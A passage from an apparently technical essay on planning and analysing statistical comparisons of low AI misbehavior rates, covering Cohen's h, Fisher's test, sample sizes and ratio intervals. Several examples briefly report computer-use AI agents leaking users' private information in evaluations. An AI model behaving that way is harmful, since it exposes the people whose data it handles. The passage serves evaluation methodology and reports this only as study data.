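The variances of independent errors add, so the standard error of an observed $h$ is $\sqrt{1/n_A + 1/n_B}$, the formula given in the documentation for the R function *h_prop*. With 1,000 trials of each version, the standard error is 0.0447. The running example's observed $h$ of 0.0835 is therefore 1.87 standard errors from zero, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.062 (calculation). The pooled z-test gave 0.066.

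With $n$ trials of each version, the standard error is $\sqrt{2/n}$ whether or not the true rates are equal, which makes the power calculation short. A two-sided 5% test finds a significant improvement when the observed $h$ exceeds $1.96\sqrt{2/n}$. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true $h$ must be another 0.84 standard errors above this threshold, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So

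$$h = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n = 2\left(\frac{z_{\text{test}} + z_{\text{power}}}{h}\right)^2.$$

For a fall from 2% to 1%, this gives about 2,250 trials of each version (calculation).

If the groups differ in size, Cohen replaces $n$ with the harmonic mean, $2n_An_B/(n_A+n_B)$. For 10,000 trials of A and 200 of B, that is 392, so the extra trials of A add little. Cohen considers this adjustment accurate unless one group has fewer than about ten observations. That condition is too weak for rare misbehavior, because 200 trials at a true rate of 1% yield only two misbehaviors on average.

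### Why Cohen's labels mislead here

Cohen described an $h$ of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. By this standard, halving misbehavior from 2% to 1% is less than a small effect. The rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.18% to count as small, and eliminating a 1% rate entirely barely counts, with an $h$ of 0.2003 (calculation).

Cohen advised readers to avoid the labels when they had better information about what matters in their field. He explained the labels mainly with rates between 5% and 95%, where a "small" difference is 5 to 10 percentage points. He noted that the raw difference corresponding to a given $h$ shrinks toward zero as the rates approach 0% or 100%.

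The labels can lead evaluators to plan too few trials. Cohen's table requires 392 observations per group to detect a "small" effect with 80% power. By the same formula, 392 trials of each version would detect a fall from 2% to 1% only about 21% of the time (calculation).

Some researchers also misquote Cohen's labels for $h$. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, says that by standard convention an $h$ below 0.2 is small, 0.2 to 0.5 is medium and 0.5 or more is large, but Cohen called 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The mistake doesn't affect Young's main example, a guardrail model whose accuracy fell from 91.0% on public test prompts to 33.8% on new ones, because an $h$ of about 1.3 is large under either version.

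A deeper problem is that $h$ measures how detectable a change is, which may have little to do with how much it matters. All these changes have an $h$ of 0.0835 (calculation):

| Version A's true rate | Version B's true rate | A's rate divided by B's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.8% | 1.09 |
| 2% | 1% | 2 |
| 0.5% | 0.08% | 5.9 |
| 0.17% | 0% | no finite ratio |

A developer would probably care much more about the last two changes than the first. Evaluators should therefore choose the rates they want to tell apart and calculate $h$ from those, instead of starting with a value of $h$.

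### At small rates, only the counts matter

When $p$ is small, $\arcsin\sqrt p$ is almost equal to $\sqrt p$, so $h$ is about $2(\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})$. For 2% and 1%, this gives 0.0828 instead of 0.0835. With equal numbers of trials, dividing the observed $h$ by its standard error then gives approximately

$$z = \sqrt2\left(\sqrt{X_A} - \sqrt{X_B}\right),$$

where $X_A$ and $X_B$ are the numbers of misbehaviors. The number of trials has cancelled out, much as it did for Fisher's test. For 20 misbehaviors against 10, $z$ is about 1.85 (calculation).

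This is the usual square-root transformation for Poisson counts, which are counts of rare, independent events. If the count is large enough, one standard deviation is about half a unit on the square-root scale, whatever the mean. A Poisson count with a mean of 100 has a standard deviation of 10, and moving from 100 to 110 raises the square root by 0.49. With a mean of 10,000, the standard deviation is 100, and moving from 10,000 to 10,100 raises the square root by 0.50.

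### Where the approximation fails

The delta method assumes that random errors are small enough for the curve to look straight. With few expected misbehaviors, they aren't. Going from zero misbehaviors to one raises the square root by 1, while going from ten to eleven raises it by only 0.15. The next table shows how the actual variance of the transformed rate compares with the $1/n$ that the formula assumes, for small true rates (calculation):

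| Expected misbehaviors | Actual variance divided by $1/n$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 1.02 |

With 2,000 trials at a true rate of 1%, we expect 20 misbehaviors, and the variance the formula assumes is off by 2%. With 100 trials at the same rate, we expect one, and the actual variance is 61% higher than the formula assumes.

The error is worse if evaluators also use $h$ as a significance test, as Cohen's chapter allows. Two misbehaviors against none then count as a significant difference, with a $z$ of 2.0 and a p-value just under 0.05. But if the two versions were equally likely to misbehave, two misbehaviors would both come from the same version half the time. With 100 trials of each version and a true rate of 1% for both, this test has a false-alarm rate of about 19%, compared with 1.3% for the pooled z-test (calculation).

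A footnote to Cohen's conversion table fixes this by replacing the transformed rate of zero with $2\arcsin\sqrt{1/(4n)}$ when the observed count is zero, as if there had been a quarter of a misbehavior. With 100 trials of each version, the smallest significant result is then four misbehaviors against none, as in the pooled z-test, and the false-alarm rate drops to about 1.4% (calculation). The adjustment is easy to miss. *Effect size calculation for proportions* (Champely), the help page for the widely used R package pwr, gives a formula for $h$ that doesn't include it.

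Using $h$ only for planning avoids false alarms, but the formula can still overestimate power. For a fall from 2% to 1% with 100 trials of each version, it puts power at about 9%, while the pooled z-test has about 5% and Fisher's test about 0.6%. For the fall from 0.17% to 0% in the earlier table, it puts power at 80% with about 2,250 trials of each version, but A would misbehave only about four times on average. The pooled z-test is significant only with at least four misbehaviors against none, which would happen about 55% of the time. Fisher's test needs at least six, which would happen about 20% of the time (calculation).

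An evaluator should therefore work out the expected number of misbehaviors from each version before trusting the answer. The approximation is good when both numbers are at least ten and usable when they are at least five. For the planned fall from 2% to 1%, the expected numbers are about 45 from A and 23 from B, both well above ten.

### Checks against exact power

The arcsine formula is older than Cohen's chapter. Vorburger and Munoz (2009), in *Approximations to Power When Comparing Two Small Independent Proportions*, credit it to a 1957 textbook by Cochran and Cox. Cohen preferred it to the alternatives because it suits power analysis. He thought the tests for two proportions would give nearly the same results unless samples were small.

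Calculating exact power for Fisher's test once took a lot of work, so statisticians looked for better approximations. Walters (1979), in *In Defence of the Arc Sine Approximation*, added a continuity correction to the formula. It replaces $p_A$ with $p_A - 1/(2n)$ and $p_B$ with $p_B + 1/(2n)$ before transforming them, which moves each rate half a count toward the other, as Yates's correction does. Dobson and Gebski (1986) used this version to calculate sample sizes. Vorburger and Munoz report that both they and Ury (1981) found corrected formulas much closer to the exact power of Fisher's test with samples of 30, but those checks only covered rates between 10% and 90%.

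Vorburger and Munoz repeated the comparison for small rates. The table gives some of their results for one-sided tests at the 5% level, along with two values that we calculated from the uncorrected formula, marked with an asterisk:

| Trials in each group | True rates | Exact power of Fisher's test | Uncorrected arcsine | Walters's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.5% and 0.1% | 6% | 60% | 22% |
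| 300 | 2% and 0.5% | 34% | 54% | 37% |
| 750 | 1% and 0.5% | 19% | 31%* | 21% |
| 1,500 | 1% and 0.5% | 40% | 49%* | 40% |

With 30 trials, neither formula is usable, because even the group with the higher rate is expected to have only about two events. With 300 or more trials, Walters's correction comes close. Vorburger and Munoz found a corrected chi-squared formula more accurate for the smallest rates at 300 and 750 trials, but at 1,500 trials they recommend Walters's correction for all the rates they tested.

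They conclude that the uncorrected formulas greatly overestimate power. That is true for Fisher's test. For the pooled z-test, however, the ordinary normal approximation gives a power of about 48% in the last row, close to the uncorrected arcsine figure of 49% (calculation). Most of the gap in that row therefore comes from Fisher's test being conservative, and the arcsine approximation is fine.

The formula should match the planned test. The uncorrected formula suits the pooled z-test and, at these counts, mid-P, while Walters's formula suits Fisher's test. For a fall from 2% to 1% with 1,000 trials per group and a two-sided test, the uncorrected formula gives 46% power and Walters's gives 39% (calculation). Both are within about a percentage point of the earlier estimates for the corresponding tests.

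Why the correction works is less clear. Gordon and Watson (1996), in *The myth of continuity-corrected sample size formulae*, challenge the usual explanation for a related formula by Casagrande, Pike and Smith, which also approximates sample sizes for Fisher's test. An evaluator can avoid the question by calculating exact power.

### A missing factor of two

AI researchers still use $h$ to plan and describe evaluations, but some of their calculations seem to use the formula for a single group. That formula compares one observed rate with a fixed target. Only the observed rate has random error, so the variance is $1/n$ instead of $2/n$ and the required number of trials is half as large.

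*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether computer-use AI agents disclose private information inappropriately, using 117 scenarios for each agent. It reports that a two-proportion z-test with this sample has 80% power to detect an $h$ of 0.259, or 11.7 percentage points. That $h$ matches the one-group formula, $2.80/\sqrt{117}$. The two-group formula gives 0.366, or about 16 points from the 65% baseline that the paper's figures imply (calculation). The paper's largest contrast, between agents that leaked information in 14% and 98% of scenarios, has an $h$ of 2.09, which is well above both values.

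In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a safety system for chatbots and chose an $h$ of 0.20 as the smallest clinically meaningful effect. They calculated that each model needed at least 197 conversations involving risk, which again matches the one-group formula. Cohen's table gives 392 for each of two independent groups.

Their design was paired, with each conversation run with and without the safety system, so 392 may not be the right number either. Pairing reduces the variance of a difference when the paired results tend to agree, and 197 pairs would be about right if their correlation were 0.5 (calculation). But $h$ depends only on the two overall rates, not on that correlation, so it isn't enough to determine the sample size for a paired test.

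This mistake is easy to make in software. The pwr package has separate functions for one group (pwr.p.test) and two groups (pwr.2p.test), and the example on Champely's help page uses the one-group function. An evaluator who copied it to plan a comparison of 2% with 1% would run about 1,130 trials of each version instead of 2,250, and have about 51% power instead of 80% (calculation).

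## How many trials does it take to detect a fall from 2% to 1%?

Evaluators need about 2,300 trials of each version for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, or about 2,500 if they use Fisher's exact test. The running example has 1,000 trials of each, less than half the number needed.

### The formulas

The normal formulas use the same two multipliers as the arcsine formula, 1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for 80% power. Let $\delta = p_A - p_B$ be the true fall and $\bar p$ the average of the two rates. For the pooled z-test, the requirement is

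$$\delta = 1.960\sqrt{\frac{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}} + 0.842\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}.$$

The first square root is the standard error that the test uses, which assumes a common rate. The second is the actual spread of the observed fall when the rates differ. Solving for $n$ and substituting 2% and 1% gives (calculation, as for all the trial counts below unless a source is named):

$$n = \frac{\left(1.960\sqrt{0.02955} + 0.842\sqrt{0.02950}\right)^2}{0.01^2} = \frac{(0.3369+0.1446)^2}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}319.$$

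If the test uses the unpooled standard error instead, both square roots are the same and the formula simplifies:

$$n = \frac{(1.960+0.842)^2\,(0.0196+0.0099)}{0.0001} = 7.849 \times 295 \approx 2{,}316.$$

The arcsine formula replaces the difference with Cohen's $h$, which is 0.08346 for these rates:

$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.960+0.842}{0.08346}\right)^2 = 2 \times 33.57^2 \approx 2{,}254.$$

For Fisher's exact test, the usual approximation starts from the pooled answer before rounding, 2,318.2, and applies a continuity correction:

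$$n_c = \frac{n}{4}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{4}{n\delta}}\right)^2 = 579.54 \times \left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{4}{23.18}}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}515.$$

The first three answers are within 3% of each other because they approximate nearly the same test. The fourth is higher because Fisher's test is conservative. The continuity correction shrinks the observed fall by $1/n$, and offsetting that takes about $2/\delta$ extra trials of each version, or 200 here.

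Evaluators should use the formula that matches the test they plan to run:

| Planned test | Formula | Trials of each version |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled z-test or mid-P | Pooled normal | 2,319 |
| Unpooled z-test, or checking whether the Wald interval excludes zero | Unpooled normal | 2,316 |
| Test based on $h$ | Arcsine | 2,254 |
| Fisher's exact test | Continuity-corrected normal | 2,515 |
| Fisher's exact test | Arcsine with Walters's correction | about 2,455 |

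SAS's *The POWER Procedure* also uses the pooled formula for Pearson's chi-squared test and Walters's formula for Fisher's. According to Minitab's *2-Sample % Defective Test*, the program's Assistant instead uses Fisher's test but calculates power for a normal-approximation test, because the exact power is hard to derive. With 2,319 trials of each version, Fisher's test would have about 77% power instead of 80%.

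### How close are the formulas to exact answers?

The closest published checks use slightly different rates. Vorburger and Munoz calculated exact power for one-sided Fisher's tests with 1,500 observations per group. For rates of 1.5% and 0.7%, the exact power was 62%, Walters's formula gave 62% and the continuity-corrected normal formula gave 61%. For 1.5% and 0.5%, the figures were 84%, 84% and 82%. The corrected normal formula slightly underestimates power, so 2,515 is probably a little more than Fisher's test needs.

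In *Sample size calculation for differences between two very small proportions*, an exchange on a mailing list for R users, Schwartz (2010) compared several programs on much lower rates, medical failure rates of 0.154% and 0.234%. The Fisher's test option in G*Power, a free power calculator, gave 49,851 patients per group, while the ordinary normal formula gave 47,490. The continuity-corrected formula gives about 49,960. Schwartz also simulated 500 experiments with 50,000 patients per group, and about 80% were significant under Fisher's test.

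For 2% and 1%, we refined the normal approximation to account for how the pooled test's standard error increases with the number of misbehaviors. This gives about 2,270 trials of each version for the pooled z-test and about 2,470 for Fisher's test. The mid-P test should need about as many as the pooled z-test, since the two nearly always agree when both versions misbehave at least a few times. Boschloo's test never needs more trials than Fisher's, and it matched mid-P in the small example from Lydersen and colleagues.

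An evaluator can get an exact figure with Fay's R package. Its function `ss2x2` finds the sample size for Fisher's test, and `SS2x2` does the same for any test the user supplies, including mid-P or Boschloo's. The search is slow when the rates are close, so the documentation suggests starting from the approximate answer. The default power is 80% for `ss2x2` and 90% for `SS2x2`.

Adding a few trials can lower exact power, as we saw with Fisher's test. Krishnamoorthy and Peng's *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion* shows that power also rises and falls this way in tests of a single rate. An evaluator gains little by choosing carefully between 2,254 and 2,319 trials, and would do better to round up to 2,400, or to 2,600 for Fisher's test.

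### Counting misbehaviors instead of trials

There is a quicker way to reach the same answer. With equal numbers of trials, Fisher's test was almost the same as a test of whether a coin is fair. If the rates are 2% and 1%, about two thirds of the misbehaviors come from A, so the experiment has to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads two times in three. The number of flips this takes, with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, is

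$$\left(\frac{1.960\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}+0.842\sqrt{\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13}}{\tfrac23-\tfrac12}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.980+0.397}{0.1667}\right)^2 \approx 68.$$

To detect a fall from 2% to 1%, evaluators need about 68 misbehaviors in total across the two versions. Running 100 trials of each version produces three on average, two from A and one from B, so reaching 68 takes roughly 2,270 trials per version. With Fisher's test, evaluators need about 74 misbehaviors.

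This calculation ignores the thousands of trials without misbehavior, but they hold very little information about the ratio of the rates. Heimann, Von Tress and Gasparini (2014) prove this in *Exact and Asymptotic Inference in Clinical Trials with Small Event Rates* for clinical trials that run until a fixed number of events has occurred. In large samples, looking only at how the events split between the groups loses a share of the information equal to the control group's event rate, which would be 2% for version A.

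The same 68 misbehaviors are enough to detect a halving at any low rate, but collecting them takes ten times as many trials when the rates are ten times lower. The number of misbehaviors needed changes with the size of the relative fall. Detecting a fall of three quarters takes about 19, a fall of one quarter about 380, and a fall of one tenth about 2,800.

Counting events is also a good check on software and published tables. The person Schwartz was answering had found a sample size of about 20,000 in a table. If that meant 20,000 patients per group, the trial would have produced about 78 failures, but it takes about 180 to tell those two rates apart.

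### Running until there are enough misbehaviors

The trial counts above depend on guesses about the true rates, and a wrong guess can leave the test with too little power. If evaluators plan for a fall from 2% to 1% but the true rates are 1% and 0.5%, their 2,319 trials of each version will produce about 35 misbehaviors in total instead of 70, and their power will be about 51%.

One solution is to fix the number of misbehaviors instead of the number of trials. Heimann and colleagues describe this design for a trial of an antibiotic that might halve the rate of a serious eye infection after cataract surgery, from 0.1% to 0.05%. With 60% of patients assigned to the antibiotic, the trial would stop after 94 infections, which gives 90% power at a one-sided level of 2.5%. The trial would need more than 100,000 patients. If the infection rate turned out lower than expected, the trial would take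 longer but keep its power. Fisher's test is still valid under this design, and so is a simpler binomial test of how the infections split between the groups.

AI evaluators could do the same by assigning each new trial to version A or B at random and stopping after, say, 74 misbehaviors. They would need to cap the total number of trials in case both versions misbehave very rarely.

Stopping as soon as the difference becomes significant produces more false alarms, because each look at the data is another chance for one. An evaluator who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has a false-alarm rate of about 14%. Heimann and colleagues allow a look after every infection but compensate by lowering the final significance level from 2.5% to 2%. In their example this doesn't change the final test, because with 94 infections the exact test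 already had a false-alarm rate of only 1.93%. Very early looks are of little use, though. Even if the antibiotic did halve the rate, the chance that an interim look would stop the trial for success wouldn't reach 20% until there had been 57 infections.

### Other targets

The next table shows how many trials each goal requires. Each row uses a two-sided 5% test with 80% power unless otherwise noted.

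| Goal | Pooled normal | Arcsine | Continuity-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | 2,319 | 2,254 | 2,515 |
| 2% to 1%, 90% power | 3,103 | about 3,017 | 3,300 |
| 2% to 1%, one-sided test | 1,826 | 1,776 | 2,021 |
| 4% to 2% | 1,141 | 1,110 | 1,239 |
| 2% to 1.5% | about 10,800 | about 10,700 | about 11,200 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | about 23,500 | about 22,800 | about 25,500 |

The one-sided test needs about a fifth fewer trials than the two-sided test. Raising power from 80% to 90% requires about a third more trials and halves the chance of missing a real improvement.

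Evaluators can also save trials if they already know version A's rate. If it were exactly 2%, they would only need to test whether B's rate differs from 2%. Krishnamoorthy and Peng give the formula for this case:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.960\sqrt{0.02\times0.98}+0.842\sqrt{0.01\times0.99}\right)^2}{0.01^2} = \frac{(0.2744+0.0837)^2}{0.0001} \approx 1{,}283.$$

In their checks for two-sided tests, this formula was within 2% of the exact answer whenever the test needed more than 200 trials, but they checked no rates below 30%. The formula's result here is slightly more than half of 2,319 because the test now uses the standard error at a rate of 2%, where counts vary more than at the pooled rate of 1.5%.

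A large earlier test gives a close, though not exact, estimate of A's rate. If evaluators already had 10,000 trials of A, they would need about 1,440 trials of B. This works only if both sets of trials used the same prompts, settings and grader.

### What smaller studies can detect

Many safety evaluations have far fewer trials than this. For a true fall from 2% to 1%, the two-sided tests have the following power:

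| Trials of each version | Expected misbehaviors, A and B | Pooled z-test, normal formula | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 and 1 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 4 and 2 | 13% | 4% |
| 500 | 10 and 5 | 25% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 20 and 10 | 45% | 38% |
| 2,000 | 40 and 20 | 74% | 70% |

The normal formula is too optimistic in the first two rows, where exact calculation gives about 5% and 11%.

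With 100 trials of each version, even a fall from 2% to zero would usually go undetected. If version B never misbehaves, Fisher's test detects the difference only when version A misbehaves at least six times. At a true rate of 2%, that happens in only about 1.5% of experiments. The pooled z-test requires at least four misbehaviors from A, which happens about 14% of the time.

### Why significant results from weak studies exaggerate

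An evaluator with 200 trials of each version might still get a significant result by luck. But the smallest significant improvement in the pooled z-test is four misbehaviors against none, an observed fall of two percentage points. If the true fall is one point, every significant improvement is at least twice the true fall, and the average significant improvement is about 2.9 points.

This happens because an observed fall of one point isn't significant in a small study, so only experiments in which chance inflated the difference reach significance. With 1,000 trials of each version, the average significant improvement is about 1.5 points, and with 2,319 it is about 1.1. A small study can also get the direction wrong. With 200 trials of each, about one significant result in 40 would make version B look worse.

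The exaggeration is especially harmful when developers publish only the comparisons that reached significance. Several small studies may all report that misbehavior fell by three points because smaller falls missed the significance threshold and went unpublished. A reader who sees only the published studies may mistake their agreement for consistent evidence.

### Why observed power adds nothing

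When a study finds no significant difference, evaluators sometimes recalculate its power using the difference they observed. In the running example, the observed rates are 2% and 1%, which gives a power of 45%. This figure does not by itself show that the study found nothing because it was too small.

But observed power is determined by the p-value, so it adds no information. If the observed difference is $z$ standard errors from zero, observed power is approximately the area of the normal curve below $z - 1.96$. This is about 45% at $z = 1.84$ (p = 0.066) and about 50% at p = 0.05. Every non-significant result therefore has an observed power below about 50%, and every highly significant one has an observed power close to 100%.

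The power we calculated in advance for 1,000 trials of each version was also 45%, but that number was useful because it measured how often an experiment of this size would detect a fall from 2% to 1%. It would still have been 45% if the observed counts had been 15 and 15.

Goel and Gurevych report retrospective power of at least 99.7% for four of their main comparisons of computer-use agents. Those figures mostly reflect how large the observed differences were, and at least one seems too high even as a measure of retrospective power. In that comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked private information in 14% of scenarios when it read them as text and in 43% when it had to operate the apps itself. The reported 99.7% matches a one-group formula with 50 scenarios, but the 43% comes from only 14 runs in which the agent got far enough to count. With 14 runs in one group and 117 in the other, treated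 as independent, the power would be about 65%. Goel and Gurevych warn about the small denominator and advise against treating the size of the shift as precise.

### Why a non-significant result doesn't show equality

In the running example, the Newcombe interval for the fall runs from −0.09 to 2.16 percentage points. The data are therefore still compatible with no change, but the observed counts are about five times as likely if the true rates are 2% and 1% as if both are 1.5%. Reporting that the versions "perform the same" would mean choosing a value near the low end of the interval.

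Some recent papers are careful not to treat a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference. Goel and Gurevych describe their smaller ablations as non-significant contrasts rather than equivalences. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested warnings that help AI agents recover from faulty tool results, and they write that changing the detail or timing of the warnings produced "no detectable differences".

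To show that two versions are practically equal, evaluators must first choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant. If that margin is half a percentage point, they can claim equivalence when the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5 points. If both true rates are 1.5%, they need about 10,100 trials of each version for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, more than four times as many as for detecting a fall from 2% to 1%. To show only that B is no more than half a point worse, they would need about 7,300 trials of each version with a one-sided 5% test. For tests against a margin like this, SAS recommends the Farrington–Manning score test over Pearson's, because Pearson's standard error is calculated as if the two rates were equal.

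### Planning for interval width

Instead of planning to reach significance, evaluators can plan for an interval that is narrow enough to be useful. If they want a 95% interval for the difference with a margin of $w$, they need about

$$n = \frac{1.960^2\left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{w^2}.$$

At rates of 2% and 1%, estimating the difference with a margin of error of half a percentage point takes about 4,530 trials of each version, and a margin of one percentage point takes about 1,130.

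The two kinds of planning are closely related. If the margin equals the true fall, the interval excludes zero only about half the time, so power is about 50%. For 80% power, the margin has to be about 70% of the fall, because 1.96 is 70% of 2.80. The fall here is 1 point, so 2,319 trials of each version give a margin of about 0.7 points. Such an experiment will typically show that misbehavior fell, but the fall could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 points.

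I think planning for interval width suits most model comparisons better than planning for power, because a developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know how much the rate changed. It still requires a guess at the rates, but not at the size of the fall. Planning for power makes more sense when one specific change would trigger a decision, for example when a policy requires proof of improvement before release.

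For a single rate, Krishnamoorthy and Peng give a formula for the number of trials required for a Wilson interval. At a true rate of 1%, a margin of half a percentage point requires about 1,610 trials, compared with about 1,520 for the Wald interval. They found that the formula often matched the exact answer, but they tested it only at rates of 5% and above.

### What recent AI evaluations could detect

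Some AI papers report a minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference that a study of their size would detect with a stated power. Goel and Gurevych give 11.7 points for 117 scenarios, as discussed earlier, and 17.2 points for a smaller test with 50. The second figure also matches the one-group formula. With two independent groups, the minimum would be about 23 points. But their agents faced the same scenarios, which may make the comparisons more sensitive.

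In their main test, Panthi and Abdelfattah used 80 tasks per model and found that warnings raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. A test of one model on 80 tasks with warnings and 80 without would have 80% power to detect a rise of about this size if the two sets of results were independent. They paired the results by task and combined models, so their power was different.

These sample sizes are big enough to detect large effects, but too small for comparing low misbehavior rates. By the arcsine formula, 117 trials of each version would give 80% power to detect a rise from 2% to about 10%, but less than 80% power to detect any fall from 2%, even a fall to zero. With 1,000 trials of each, evaluators would have 80% power to detect a fall from 2% to about 0.6%.

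Large developers can detect much smaller falls when they automate testing. If Anthropic's margins of error for harmful responses in claude.ai were 95% margins from independent trials, they implied about 28,000 trials of each model, which would be enough to detect a fall from 1% to about 0.8%.

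## Should the change be reported as a difference or as a ratio?

Evaluators should report both the difference and the ratio. In the running example, the observed rate fell by one percentage point, from 2% to 1%. Readers need the ratio to know that half the misbehavior disappeared, and the difference to know how much misbehavior that was.

The difference is $p_A - p_B$ and the ratio of rates is $p_A/p_B$. The odds ratio compares odds instead of rates, where the odds are the probability that a trial shows misbehavior divided by the probability that it doesn't:

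$$\frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_B/(1-p_B)} = \frac{p_A}{p_B}\times\frac{1-p_B}{1-p_A}.$$

When both rates are small, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of rates. For rates of 2% and 1%, the ratio of rates is 2 and the odds ratio is 2 × 0.99/0.98, or about 2.02. For rates of 60% and 30%, the ratio of rates is still 2 but the odds ratio is 3.5 (calculation). Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, warn that medical researchers often misread an odds ratio as a ratio of rates, which exaggerates the effect. This mistake is harmless when the misbehavior is rare.

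The ratio of rates depends heavily on which outcome evaluators count. Developers often publish the share of harmless responses, which in the running example rose from 98% to 99%. The ratio of those shares is 1.01, which looks like almost no change, even though the rate of misbehavior halved. Switching outcomes only reverses the sign of the difference and inverts the odds ratio, but it changes both the size and the precision of the ratio of rates. Higgins and colleagues' rule of thumb is to count the less common outcome, which here is misbehavior.

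### What each measure tells a decision-maker

A developer deciding whether an improvement is worth making needs to know the difference. If real use resembled the test, a fall from 2% to 1% would prevent ten incidents per thousand uses. A fall from 0.2% to 0.1% would prevent only one, although the ratio is the same.

Medical reports often invert the difference to get the number of patients a doctor must treat to help one more. Here that gives one incident avoided per 100 uses. The inverted figure is awkward when the interval for the difference contains zero, as Fagerland and colleagues explain. The Newcombe interval of −0.09 to 2.16 points becomes a range that runs from one incident avoided per 46 uses, through infinity, to one incident caused per 1,140 uses (calculation). The difference is easier to read as incidents per thousand uses.

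The ratio is more useful for judging whether a safety measure worked, or for predicting its effect where the starting rate is different. Test prompts usually provoke far more misbehavior than ordinary use does. Suppose version A misbehaves in 2% of trials and version B in 1%, but version A misbehaves in only 0.01% of real conversations. Halving that rate to predict version B's gives 0.005%, which is a sensible guess, whereas subtracting one percentage point gives an impossible negative rate.

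*Relative risk reduction is not enough*, an article on heart and kidney trials, recommends this kind of calculation for patients, multiplying a ratio that applies to them by their own starting risk. For the imaginary deployment above, the estimate is five incidents avoided per 100,000 conversations. Counting only the uncertainty in the ratio, and using the interval worked out below, the range is from 7.6 incidents avoided to 0.6 added per 100,000 (calculation).

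The ratio may not stay the same across settings either. In medicine, relative effects are generally more stable than differences when the starting risk changes, according to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*. Nobody has established the same for language models, and Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 give reason to doubt it. The older model's harmful-response rate was about 3.1 times the newer one's in claude.ai, but about 0.7 times without a system prompt (calculation). A developer who wants to know the effect in deployment has to measure it there, or at least test on prompts sampled from real use.

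Readers also tend to overestimate an effect when they see only a ratio. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomized medical trials, notes this problem among both clinicians and the public. It asks for both the difference and the ratio, each with an interval, whenever the main outcome is yes or no. Reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found that only 8% to 20% of trials reported both.

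### The log interval

A ratio of 0.5 (a halving) and a ratio of 2 (a doubling) are opposite changes of the same size, but their average is 1.25 instead of 1. Their logarithms are symmetric around zero, since $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ and $\log 2 = 0.69$. The standard interval, which Katz and colleagues published in 1978, therefore treats the logarithm of the observed ratio as roughly normally distributed.

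The delta method gives its standard error. The slope of $\log p$ is $1/p$, so the variance of $\log\hat p$ is about

$$\frac{1}{p^2}\times\frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac{1}{np}-\frac1n.$$

Replacing $np$ with the observed count $X$ and adding the variances for the two versions gives the Katz interval:

$$\log\frac{\hat p_A}{\hat p_B} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{X_A}-\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{X_B}-\frac{1}{n_B}}.$$

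In the running example, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.05+0.10-0.002} = 0.385$ and the limits on the log scale are $0.693 \pm 0.754$. Exponentiating gives a ratio of 2.0 with a 95% interval of 0.94 to 4.25 (calculation). Equivalently, B's rate is 0.5 times A's, with an interval of 0.24 to 1.06, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about three quarters to a slight rise.

The smaller count largely determines the ratio's precision. Even if evaluators knew A's rate exactly, B's ten misbehaviors would leave the ratio uncertain by a factor of about 1.85 in each direction (calculation).

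### When one version never misbehaves

If either count is zero, the Katz formula divides by zero and gives no interval. With 100 trials of each version and true rates of 2% and 1%, this happens in 45% of experiments. With 1,000 trials of each, it almost never does (calculation).

The traditional fix is the adjusted log interval, which adds half a misbehavior and half a trial to each version and then applies the same formula. For 5 of 1,000 against 0 of 1,000, the estimated ratio becomes 5.5/0.5 = 11, with an interval of 0.61 to 199. But the observed ratio is infinite, and the 11 comes mostly from the choice of one half. Adding a tenth instead would give 51 (calculation).

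Unequal numbers of trials make this worse. Adding half a misbehavior raises the rate by 0.005 percentage points for a version with 10,000 trials and by 0.25 points for one with 200. Tsujimoto, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2024) note that such fixed corrections bias estimates when researchers combine several studies, but remain common partly because software applies them by default.

In *On Logit Confidence Intervals for the Odds Ratio with Small Samples*, Agresti (1999) suggests replacing the finite upper limit with infinity if B never misbehaves in the trials, because the data are then compatible with an arbitrarily large odds ratio.

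The Koopman score interval does this without any added constant. It works like the Miettinen–Nurminen interval for a difference, but with candidate ratios. If $\tilde p_A$ and $\tilde p_B$ are the best-fitting rates with a given ratio, the interval includes that ratio when

$$\frac{(X_A-n_A\tilde p_A)^2}{n_A\tilde p_A(1-\tilde p_A)}+\frac{(X_B-n_B\tilde p_B)^2}{n_B\tilde p_B(1-\tilde p_B)} \le 3.84.$$

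At a ratio of 1 this is Pearson's chi-squared test, so the interval always agrees with the pooled z-test. When B never misbehaves and both versions have the same large number of trials, the lower limit is roughly $X_A/3.84$, so four misbehaviors by A and none by B are just enough to exclude a ratio of 1 (calculation).

An evaluator who needs guaranteed coverage can use the exact conditional interval for the odds ratio, which comes from inverting Fisher's exact test. Fisher's test assumes an odds ratio of 1. For any other odds ratio $\theta$, the probability that A accounts for $k$ of the $t$ misbehaviors is

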